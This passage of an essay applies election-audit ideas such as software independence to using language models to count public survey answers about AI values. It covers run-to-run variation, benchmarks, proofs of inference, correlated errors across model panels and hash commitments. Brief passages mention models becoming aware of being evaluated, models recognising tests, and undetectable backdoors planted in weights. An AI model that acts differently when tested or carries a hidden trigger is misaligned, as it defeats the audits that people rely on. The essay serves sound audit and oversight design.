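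Jamroga and colleagues recognise this problem in elections where software breaks ties. A single election cannot show whether the software had ruled out some of the possible results. They define a stricter property, software resilience, which requires altered software to be able to produce exactly the same set of accepted results as correct software. Because one election cannot show this either, they suggest taking the choice away from the software and using something like a public coin toss. A survey could use a simpler rule, set before the count, that leaves ambiguous answers out of both totals. Support would then win by 200, provided that people, not the model, decided which answers were ambiguous. The organisation would also need to commit in advance to one run or to a way of combining several. Otherwise, it could run the model ten times and publish the result it liked best.

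Recent measurements suggest that labels often change between runs, but that totals change much less. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models sorted arguments into types three times, and each gave the same label every time for between 81.1% and 89.1% of items. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human coders ranged from 0.363 to 0.468 across ten runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reiter and colleagues estimated that the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points between runs of the same setup and 5.6 points between task designs. Sorting survey answers is a different task, but if these figures are even roughly right for it, rerunning the model would rarely reverse a 52% to 48% result, while a different and equally reasonable task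 design easily could.

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so it should give the same output every time. Some models don't offer that setting, including two of the eight that Pipal and colleagues tested.

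Hosted models vary even at temperature 0, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. The server processes requests from many customers together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A customer who sends the same answer twice may therefore get slightly different probabilities.

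These small differences matter most when the model is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that the variation remaining at temperature 0 is limited to the few items on which a model is almost evenly split between two options. In a survey, those would tend to be the borderline answers, which decide a close result.

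Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the chips add in the same order whatever the size of the group. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a widely available way to do this. An organisation that runs its own model could then repeat a count and get identical labels. This would make the pipeline easier to investigate, but the count could still be wrong, because any labelling errors would recur in every run.

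### Where a value-setting pipeline ends

An election is over once officials have established who won, and nobody expects the count to guarantee what the winner does in office. A company that lets the public set values for its AI system promises more. It turns the answers into a tally, turns the tally into written principles, and trains a model to follow them. The company could call the tally, the principles or the trained model's behavior the outcome. The election literature has no equivalent of the last two steps, so we have to infer how the definition applies to them.

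If "outcome" means the tally, the standard applies fully, because the pipeline produces a majority on a fixed question. But the company could publish a correct tally and then ignore it.

If the outcome is the written principles, checking it depends on how the company turns the participants' votes into principles. If the company promises to adopt, word for word, every statement that wins a majority, anyone can find a drafting program's errors by comparing the principles with the winning statements. If a person or a language model drafts the principles more freely, someone has to check them one at a time, like the claims in a summary. Suppose that 52% of participants say the AI system should sometimes refuse lawful requests on moral grounds, and the published principle is that it "must refuse any request it considers immoral". A reader with both texts can see that the principle goes further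 than the majority did. It would be harder to settle whether "may decline in serious cases" is a fair rendering, and the company would have to specify in its drafting rule how much freedom the drafter has.

If the outcome is the trained model's behaviour, the definition no longer works as a whole. The software now includes the training process and everything the provider does to the model afterwards. The outcome consists of the model's responses to every request anyone might make, rather than one of a short list of results. Auditors can read only some of those responses, and a principle such as "sometimes refuse" permits many patterns of behaviour.

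Unlike an election result, a model's behaviour can also change after the audit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

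A company can still make narrower claims about behaviour that people could check. It might publish 500 requests, say how often the model refused them on a given date, and release the responses for anyone to read. If the responses showed that training had gone wrong, the company could retrain the model without asking the public again, as long as it had kept the public's answers. But a statement like "the public decided how our AI behaves" covers all three stages, and an audit of the tally supports only the first.

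## Why testing, certifying or duplicating the model is not enough

Rereading thousands of answers is slow, so an organisation might prefer to find reasons to trust the software, as American election officials were tempted to do. In 2008 Rivest considered three proposals for making software-dependent voting machines acceptable: test them during the election, check that they run the certified program, or run several vendors' systems side by side. He concluded that none could replace software independence. Each proposal now has a counterpart for counting opinions with language models, and some of these work much better than anything election officials had in 2008.

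### Testing the model on other answers

In parallel testing, officials set aside a few voting machines on election day, enter votes they have written down beforehand and compare the totals. Rivest thought this could give at best a rough idea of the software's accuracy. Officials who relied on it to catch a wrong outcome would have to test very thoroughly at every election, which he considered impractical. They would also have to assume that no voter was secretly signaling to malicious code whether the election was a test or real, for example by touching the screen in an agreed pattern.

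Researchers usually test language models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score many models. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a benchmark for public opinion. The researchers wrote ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and online identity, and collected written answers to each from 300 Americans, 3,000 in all. Five models turned batches of these opinions into 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was and how suitable it was for making policy.

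The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model that predicts how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries from 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, at 0.622, and the smallest Qwen3 model scored lowest, at 0.550. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100.

The benchmark also revealed a weakness that almost all the models shared. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented people who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers instead used software to identify unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, though the two methods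 picked mostly different people. Groups chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

Benchmarking is especially useful here, because someone checking a single summary would probably miss such a small but consistent bias. But the scores depend on an automatic judge that is itself a language model, and its ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. That was far better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model the researchers tried, but the judge may still handle unusual opinions poorly too.

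DeliberationBank scores summaries, so it couldn't show whether support really won the invented survey about AI refusals. A benchmark for labelling answers would be more relevant, but it would still measure average accuracy on other people's answers to other questions. The survey result depends on whether the model's errors favour one side by more than 200 answers in 10,000, which depends on how these participants expressed themselves on this question. DeliberationBank scores also varied by topic. Models tended to score higher on topics where opinions were concentrated, such as tipping, than on topics where they were scattered, such as influencers.

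The organisation could test the model on answers from the survey itself. Suppose about 15% of the labels are wrong, and people check 900 labels at random to estimate how far the errors favour one side. Their estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is too wide when 2 points would reverse the result. They could narrow the margin by reading more answers, but they would then be auditing the count rather than testing the model.

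Rivest's concern that software could recognise a test is also more realistic for language models than it was for voting machines. Many benchmarks are public, so a model's training data may include the questions. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model's awareness of being evaluated can increase during training. The provider may also have changed the model since it was tested.

### Proving which model ran

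Rivest called the second proposal software verification, which means checking that a voting machine is running the certified version of its program. No voting system of the time allowed this. He added that even a successful check could not show that the certified program was free of errors.

Customers of hosted language models have a similar problem, because they see only what the provider's server returns. A survey organisation therefore has good reason to want to know what the server ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as substituting a smaller model, cutting off part of the input or storing the model's weights less precisely. Honest providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented its software from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some English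 prompts produced Thai or Chinese characters.

The easiest check is to repeat the count, since an organisation can make a downloaded model give identical labels every time. But the labels can't be expected to match exactly when the chips or the serving software differ. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called Token-DiFR for such cases. The provider and the checker agree in advance on a seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The checker then runs the provider's output through a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the one the copy would have chosen. More than 98% of the tokens match when the provider has been honest. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the provider and the checker used different chips. The labels from a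 large survey would easily exceed 300 tokens, though a one-word label may reveal less about the model than ordinary prose.

Token-DiFR requires the checker to have a copy of the model's weights, so the public can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-4o. Some other methods rely on the provider to send a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it and obtain a perfect fingerprint. In a survey, someone could type in the labels they wanted and generate the fingerprints afterwards.

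Hardware attestation doesn't require the customer to have the weights. The model runs in a sealed-off part of the computer, and the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so a customer can check it remotely. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google were building such services by June 2026. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from running a model this way at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

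Customers who rely on attestation have to trust the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware, and possibly whoever has access to the building. *OTRO* includes physical attacks among the threats that the hardware protects against, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trend towards designs that give up physical protection for speed, so cloud companies must guard the machines. The second account is more specific and probably safer to plan around.

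An attested record may also cover less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses. At 74 of them, its software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature on such a record would be valid, but the record would be evidence only about the part of the page the software had read. The same could happen to a charity's 80-page consultation response if the pipeline passed only the first 20 pages to the model.

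With a cryptographic proof of inference, customers don't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then sends each response with a proof that a model with those weights could have produced it, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

Full proofs are still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. If labelling each answer took one such proof, the 10,000 survey answers would take a single machine about 45 days. Asking the model to give a reason for each label, as Consult does, would multiply that time. The same paper proposes a lighter scheme in which the provider seals a record of the whole calculation, which takes a few milliseconds, and reveals only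 selected parts of it.

Song, an independent researcher, also checks only random samples of the calculation, which allows the provider to run its usual software unchanged. By Song's own figures, a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters still took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. More importantly for a count, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every response at the default setting and pass every time.

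Song chose that threshold to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and it may be reasonable for that purpose. But suppose the model labels survey answers in batches of 50 and returns one response per batch. Someone could reverse the result by changing about one label in each response, or roughly 2% of the tokens. Even a threshold of 10%, the strictest for which Song gives a cost, would miss this.

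All these methods may improve, and some could become practical for routine use. But even a perfect proof establishes only that a particular model ran on a particular input. If the approved model labels 201 "oppose" answers as "support", each wrong label can still have a valid signature and proof. Rivest's objection to software verification therefore applies unchanged to language models.

Rivest said that officials who insisted on certifying software-dependent machines should demand published source code, evidence that the machine was running it and a formal proof that the code was correct. Someone can at least write down what "correct" means for a program that adds up votes. But a survey has only a rule written in ordinary language, which people must interpret, so there is no exact specification to prove a model correct against.

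Inspecting the weights isn't a substitute for such a proof either. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model and under standard assumptions, whoever trains the model can plant a fault that nobody could feasibly find, even with full access to the weights. This doesn't show that anyone has planted one in a commercial language model. Such a fault might make a model choose "support" whenever an answer contained some harmless phrase, and the model could still pass every inspection. People who reread the answers would see the wrong labels without finding the fault.

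### Asking several models

Rivest objected to using several voting systems at once partly for practical reasons. Officials would have had to get different vendors to build systems that worked together, which he thought would be difficult at best. This is not much of an obstacle with language models. Anyone can send the same answer to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Department for Transport already uses several models together, and Canada's government did so for one consultation. Rivest also doubted that a second software-dependent system would fix the problem with the first, and this objection has held up better.

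A panel of models looks very reliable if their errors are unrelated. Suppose three models each misread 10% of the answers and the majority label is used. Two or more would misread the same answer only 2.8% of the time. But if the same answers are difficult for all of them, adding models reduces errors much less.

Engineers once hoped to make ordinary software reliable in the same way, by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1984, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million more and compared the results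 with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students made the same mistake independently. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people working separately go wrong in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They warned that their result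 might not hold for other programs, and said that it did not make voting useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They varied the model, the coding tool and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

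Answers to a survey can be difficult in the same way. Moral language in an opposer's answer could easily mislead several models at once.

Language models tend to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing a panel's models with more accurate ones may make its members less independent of each other.

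When there are only two labels, models that are wrong about the same answer always agree. What matters then is how often they are wrong about the same answers, which researchers measure as a correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they make exactly the same ones. A panel of *n* models is worth this many independent models:

> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one household may tell a researcher less than ten strangers would. Averaging independent errors makes the result steadier in proportion to the number of models. Correlation undoes some of that gain, and the denominator measures how much. For four models with a correlation of 0.5, the calculation is:

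> 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 4 / 2.5 = 1.6

Adding more models soon helps very little, because a panel of models with correlation ρ is never worth more than 1/ρ independent models. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand models are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. For nine models with correlation ρ, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8ρ). The correlation was 0.391 on the main task, which made the panel worth 2.18 models. When the models chose the better of two chatbot responses, the correlation was 0.440, which made the panel worth about two.

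The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task that resembles sorting survey answers. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member's 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases instead of the expected 0.02%.

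The shared errors also leaned in one direction. Among the cases that all nine models got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were "contradiction" labels, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set. In a close survey, a lean like this would matter far more than the panel's overall accuracy.

Changing the prompt barely affected the correlation between the models' errors, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Human panels also shared errors, but less than the models did. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, but this estimate used labels drawn at random from a pool, which may make human panels look more independent than they are.

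Other panels have done somewhat better or worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that using different families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined models and prompts into 21 configurations, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. These studies measured different tasks, so a survey organisation would have to have people label some of its own answers to estimate how correlated the models' errors are on them.

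In the invented survey, a panel of three models could be more accurate than a single model and still produce the wrong majority. Suppose the true count is 4,900 in support and 5,100 opposed. Each model mislabels the same 250 oppose answers and makes unrelated errors on 5% of the rest, so a single model would get about 93% of the labels right. A majority vote would remove nearly all the unrelated errors and raise the accuracy to about 97%, but the 250 shared errors would remain. The panel's count would be about 5,150 in support and 4,850 opposed.

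This also limits the use of models as auditors. Anyone who doubts an auditor's vote-counting program can write their own, but few people can train their own language model, and a different company's model may produce the same wrong labels.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Auditors usually count as either independent or not, depending mostly on who pays them. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a scale from 0 to 3 that also takes account of shared technology and the quality of the evidence. An audit receives three grades:

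- **Control:** who appoints and pays the auditor. Reviewing your own work scores 0, and a body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access, scores 3.
- **Shared components:** how much technology the auditor has in common with the system under audit. Using the same model with the same prompts and tools scores 0, and sharing no trained component scores 3.
- **Evidence:** who could have altered the records without anyone noticing. An AI system's own account of what it did scores 0, and attested records score 3.

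The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weakness is enough to spoil an audit. Suppose a regulator appoints an outside firm to check the survey, but the firm uses the same model as the organisation and relies on the model's explanations of its labels. The firm scores 3 for control and 0 for the other two, so its audit gets 0. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components can't be higher than 1.

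Ghanem and Al-Bander also give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If each misreads 10% of the answers and their errors have a correlation of 0.44, both misread the same 5% or so. A second model would therefore miss about half of the first one's mistakes, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marker accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overrated models that were less accurate than it was.

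The grades are a way of thinking about audits, and nobody has measured how well they predict an audit's success. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose some of the numbers in their calculations themselves, and they admit that a 2 for control may not mean the same protection as a 2 for evidence. They also warn that a badly designed audit can get a high grade and still produce only "well-attested irrelevance". Still, the scale gives a good reason to include people when checking a language model. A person who rereads an answer shares none of the model's components, although both may struggle if the answer is ambiguous.

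### Fewer errors and easier diagnosis

Testing, verification and panels are still useful, even though none makes a count software-independent. An organisation that tests several models on its own kind of question can avoid the worst of them. Voting can also reduce errors, even when the models' errors are correlated. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. More than two thirds of the groups never failed.

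The evidence on panels of language models is more mixed. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, while Kohli's panel did clearly worse than its best member on two other sets of questions. But Kohli could identify the best member only because people had already labelled the data. An organisation that doesn't know which model is best may reasonably use a panel instead of guessing which model to choose.

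Reviewers can also use disagreement between models to choose which answers to check. Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when its members agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't, so a reviewer would find errors more often among the disputed answers. Reviewers should still read some of the answers the models agreed on, because all the models can make the same mistake.

Verification helps most after a recount has found a problem. Suppose people reread the survey answers and find that "oppose" really won. If the organisation kept the model, prompt and batches fixed, engineers can run the count again. If they get the same wrong labels, they can change the prompt or the batch size, one at a time, until they find the cause. If they get different labels, the records of what ran can help them find out whether the provider changed the model or someone altered the labels afterwards.

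## What a trustworthy record must contain

A person who rereads an answer can catch a mistake that every model made, but only if the text they read is what the participant wrote. Software independence doesn't guarantee that it is. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011), a design for election audits that the public can watch, points out that a system can be software-independent even if officials have not protected the ballots well enough to show how people voted. Rivest likewise says that records must be good enough and durable enough to use in an audit. The voting machines in Carteret County, North Carolina, did not keep such records in 2004, when a programming error permanently lost more than 4,000 votes.

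### Why a hand-marked ballot is good evidence

A ballot marked with a pen is good evidence because the voter made the marks, people can read them, officials can account for every ballot, nobody alters the ballots before the count, and later changes tend to show. A written answer to a survey can have the same properties, though some take more work to secure.

Appel and Stark observe that the marks on a hand-marked ballot necessarily reflect what the voter did. A web form comes close, because participants type their own words, but software still carries those words to a database and might cut them off at 2,000 characters. The organisation running the consultation can email participants a copy of what it received, so they can complain if it is wrong. Election officials avoid giving voters proof of how they voted because someone could use it to buy or coerce votes, but this is usually less of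 a worry in a consultation.

People must also be able to read the record without help from the counting software. Plain text qualifies, but a summary written by a model does not. Appel and Stark reject even scanned images as a substitute for paper ballots, because scanners can alter an image and have been shown to erase votes. A department that scans handwritten letters should therefore keep the originals.

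A complete record contains every submission once and in full, including emails, attachments and anything a spam filter rejected. The organisation can leave the rejected submissions out of the count, but if it deletes them, nobody can check the filter.

The organisation should lock the record before the count begins. Staff can safely correct spelling or merge two emails from the same person in a working copy, but if they edit the source record after seeing the labels, they could make the answers fit the results. Appel and Stark cite a similar case in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where election officials learned which precincts a recount would cover and then altered their tallies so that the recount would find no discrepancies. Auditors should therefore choose their sample only after the organisation has locked both the answers and the labels.

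Finally, any change to the record should be detectable. Ink marks are hard to alter neatly, and officials put numbered seals on ballot boxes to show whether they have been opened. But anyone who can edit a text file can change "should never refuse" to "should refuse" without leaving a visible trace, so a digital record needs another way to reveal changes.

### Ballots printed by a machine

A ballot-marking device prints the voter's choices on a paper ballot, which the voter is supposed to check. If the device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, every recount will count the wrong name. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) write in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that paper ballots provide no assurance unless they accurately record the votes that people expressed.

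In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters notice errors on their printed ballots. They set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with second-hand voting machines reprogrammed to print one wrong vote on every ballot. The 241 participants believed they were testing how easy a new machine was to use. They voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 ballot, then carried their printouts to a scanner. An observer noted whether each person looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and participants reported in an exit survey whether they had noticed anything odd.

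Of the 91 people who got no reminder to check, 40% looked at the printout, 6.6% told a poll worker about the error, and 7.8% correctly identified it in the survey. Neither a sign above the scanner nor a spoken reminder at check-in made a significant difference, and 11 of the 30 people in the sign group didn't notice the sign. Reminders given after the ballot had printed raised the share who told a poll worker to about 14%. People did best when they were given a written list of candidates to vote for and then asked at the scanner whether they had carefully reviewed each selection. In that group, 18 of 21 people reported the error.

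*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) attributes low detection rates mainly to people not looking. Only 25 of the 108 participants examined the altered printout, but 19 of those 25 found a change. Repeated reminders raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022) reports a later experiment that required people to check, and they made only four errors across 1,440 contests. Participants in both experiments voted from a list, which made checking easier than it would be from memory.

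Real voters don't seem to check carefully either. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47% of voters didn't inspect their printouts and the rest looked at them for an average of 3.9 seconds, though the ballot had 18 contests. *How Voters Review and Verify Ballots* (Chapman, Baumeister et al., 2024) found that voters still lacked strong habits of checking. Voters do catch some errors. In November 2023, people in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, quickly saw that their printed records were wrong in a judge's election (Walker, 2024, *Missing voting machine documents raise concern about Pa. county's testing processes*). But a fault that affects many voters gives them many chances to notice it, while an attacker could alter far fewer ballots.

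Experts disagree about whether a few alert voters are enough. Wallach argues in *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) that reasonable audits can give officials confidence in the machines while voters keep the benefits of an accessible touchscreen. Kortum and colleagues cite him for the point that a single voter who catches a machine altering a vote can prompt officials to isolate and examine the machine.

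Appel and Stark reply that if a machine tries to steal 5% of the votes and 7% of voters check carefully, about one voter in 285 will complain, and the machine will still steal 4.65% of the votes. Officials would rarely cancel an election over so few complaints, which they have no way to verify.

Appel and Stark want a voting system to be "contestable", able to produce public evidence that an outcome is untrustworthy whenever a software error has changed it. They also want it to be "defensible", able to produce convincing public evidence for a correct outcome. They think ballot-marking devices are neither. Wallach's approach might expose a clumsy attack, but Appel and Stark have the stronger case for close contests, because an investigator may find nothing if the malicious software has erased itself.

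### When software helps to write the answer

The ballot experiments can only suggest what would happen if software misreported someone's opinion. People may care less about a consultation than about an election, but a paragraph written on their behalf may be easier to check than a list of 13 contests. The safest course is to keep whatever the participant produced before any software interpreted it, and to treat the software's version as a working copy.

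For spoken answers, the record must include the recording. If someone says "I don't think it should refuse" and a transcription program writes "I do think it should refuse", the answer is counted on the wrong side, and only the recording can show the error. For translated answers, the record must include the original, and there must be auditors who read the language. Translation errors could easily favor one side, because a program that misreads a phrase common in one language may get many of its speakers wrong in the same way, and those speakers may mostly share a view.

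A chatbot that interviews people and writes up their views is more like a ballot-marking device. The source record should be the whole conversation, including the chatbot's questions, since a "yes" can't be interpreted without the question. Suppose the survey about AI refusals used such a chatbot, and faulty software wrote up 216 "oppose" answers as "support". If participants saw the write-ups and complained at the 6.6% rate from the library experiment, the organisation would receive about 14 complaints from 10,000 people. Correcting those 14 would leave about 202 errors, still enough to reverse the result. Staff would need the saved conversations to confirm that the complaints were justified and start rereading the rest, because the write-ups themselves would be in dispute.

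Some systems might instead have a model draft a statement for the participant to approve. An approved statement is better evidence than a write-up nobody has seen, because the participant chose to approve it, but it is weak evidence if people approve without reading. The organisation could ask people to choose a side before they see the draft, then show them the draft next to their choice and their own words and ask whether it matches. The library participants did best in a similar arrangement, where they had a written list to compare and were asked a direct question at the end.

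Drafted statements also make it harder to distinguish misrecording a choice from steering one, which Rivest leaves outside the definition of software independence. Suppose a participant says "probably not", the model drafts "only in extreme cases", and the participant approves. The draft may have expressed their view better than they did, or they may just have wanted to finish. The organisation needs to decide in advance whether the first reply or the approval counts as the answer. It should also keep the first reply and any rejected drafts, so that others can see how often people approved something different from what they first said.

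### The rest of the evidence trail

Even a perfect source record doesn't explain how 10,000 answers became 52% to 48%. To follow the count, and to check that the record is complete, an auditor needs the rest of the evidence trail:

- a submission list, which records every submission received and which staff keep separately from the counting software;
- the codebook, with the date on which the organisation adopted it;
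- the prompts and settings, including the model's version and the size and order of the batches;
- the label table, which gives the model's label for each numbered answer;
- the rule for turning labels into a result, stated clearly enough for anyone to redo the arithmetic;
- custody logs, which record who had access to the files and when.

The submission list corresponds to what election officials call a ballot manifest, which might list 913 boxes and show 301 ballots in box 1. Appel and Stark insist that officials must compile the manifest without relying on the voting system, which would otherwise be checking itself. People sometimes scan one box twice and forget another, and software can lose votes as well. Benaloh and colleagues report that volunteers in Humboldt County, California, rescanned the ballots from the November 2008 election and found that the county's software had silently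 discarded an entire batch.

Benaloh and colleagues' list of possible faults in electronic vote records is a useful model for the label table. A record may disagree with its ballot or match no ballot. Two records may match the same ballot, or a ballot may have no record. A label table can have the same faults, so a table with 10,000 rows doesn't necessarily cover 10,000 answers.

In each of the cases below, the organisation publishes the same result, 5,200 in support and 4,800 opposed, but oppose should have won.

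| What happened | True count, support to oppose | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted 401 oppose answers before the count | 5,200 to 5,201 | The submission list has 10,401 entries, but the source record has 10,000 |
| Someone added 401 invented support answers to the source record | 4,799 to 4,800 | The submission list has only 9,599 entries |
| Someone rewrote 201 oppose answers to express support | 4,999 to 5,001 | The text no longer matches participants' copies or a seal made earlier |
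| The model labelled 201 oppose answers as support | 4,999 to 5,001 | People reread the answers using the codebook |
| The software counted 201 support answers twice and skipped 201 oppose answers | 4,999 to 5,001 | The label table has repeated and missing answer numbers |
| The program added up the labels wrongly | 4,999 to 5,001 | Anyone can add up the label table |
| Staff widened the definition of "support" after a first count, which moved 201 answers | 4,999 to 5,001 under the original definition | The codebook's date is later than the first count's |

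Prompts and settings aren't in the table because they can't show that a label is wrong. But if an organisation announces its prompt and choice of run before the count, it can't try ten prompts and publish the result it likes best.

### Sealing a file with a hash

A digital seal relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. One widely used function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, called its hash. Changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The organisation behind the survey could use one as follows:

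1. When the survey closes, staff number the 10,000 answers and save them in one file.
2. They calculate the file's hash.
3. Before any model reads the answers, they publish the hash somewhere they cannot quietly replace it, such as a newspaper or the websites of several outside bodies.
4. After the count, they publish a hash of the label table in the same way, before anyone chooses which answers to audit.
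5. An auditor who later receives the files calculates both hashes again and compares them with the published ones.

If the hashes match, the auditor has the same files the organisation had when it published the hashes. Publishing a hash is called a commitment, because anyone who checks can then detect whether the organisation has switched to a different file.

An auditor needs the whole file to check a single hash, which is awkward if most of the answers are private. The organisation could instead commit to each answer separately, but a plain hash wouldn't hide a short answer. Anyone could hash the word "No" and look for the same string in the published list. Benaloh and colleagues, who needed to hide ballot numbers, add a long random number called a salt:

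> *y* = *H*(*b*, *u*)

In Benaloh and colleagues' scheme, *b* is the ballot number, *u* is the secret salt, *H* is the hash function and *y* is the value that officials publish. To open the commitment, officials reveal *b* and *u*, and anyone can check that hashing them with *H* gives *y*. The commitment is binding because officials can't feasibly find a different *b* and *u* that give the same *y*, so they can't change the ballot number later. It is hiding because nobody can feasibly learn *b* from *y* without the salt. Benaloh and colleagues recommend salts of at least 128 bits, which makes guessing the salt infeasible.

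In the survey, *b* could be a numbered answer. The organisation would publish 10,000 values of *y* and send each participant their own number, text and salt, so that they could confirm that their answer was on the list. If auditors drew 150 answers, the organisation could open those and leave the other 9,850 closed.

A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the commitment, not that the labels in it are right. If someone added 401 invented answers beforehand, the hash will still match. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for evidence, a record with a commitment that outsiders have witnessed can earn 2 out of 3, because the commitment exposes later tampering. The top grade requires protection against a provider that makes up records before committing to them. Producing the records inside attested hardware is one such protection, but it wouldn't stop someone from submitting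 401 fake answers through the web form.

A hash that doesn't match shows that something in the file has changed, but not what changed, who changed it or whether it matters. Saving the file in a slightly different format could cause a mismatch. If each answer has its own hash, auditors can find the ones that changed, but they need an untouched copy to restore them, because nobody can recover a text from its hash. An organisation that keeps only one copy may be able to detect tampering but not correct the result, which makes its system weakly software-independent at best.

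### Integrity and coverage

A record has integrity if nobody has altered it, and coverage if it includes everything it is supposed to include. Ghanem and Al-Bander separate the two because an unaltered record can still be incomplete, as happened when a company's software stopped reading web pages at its size limit.

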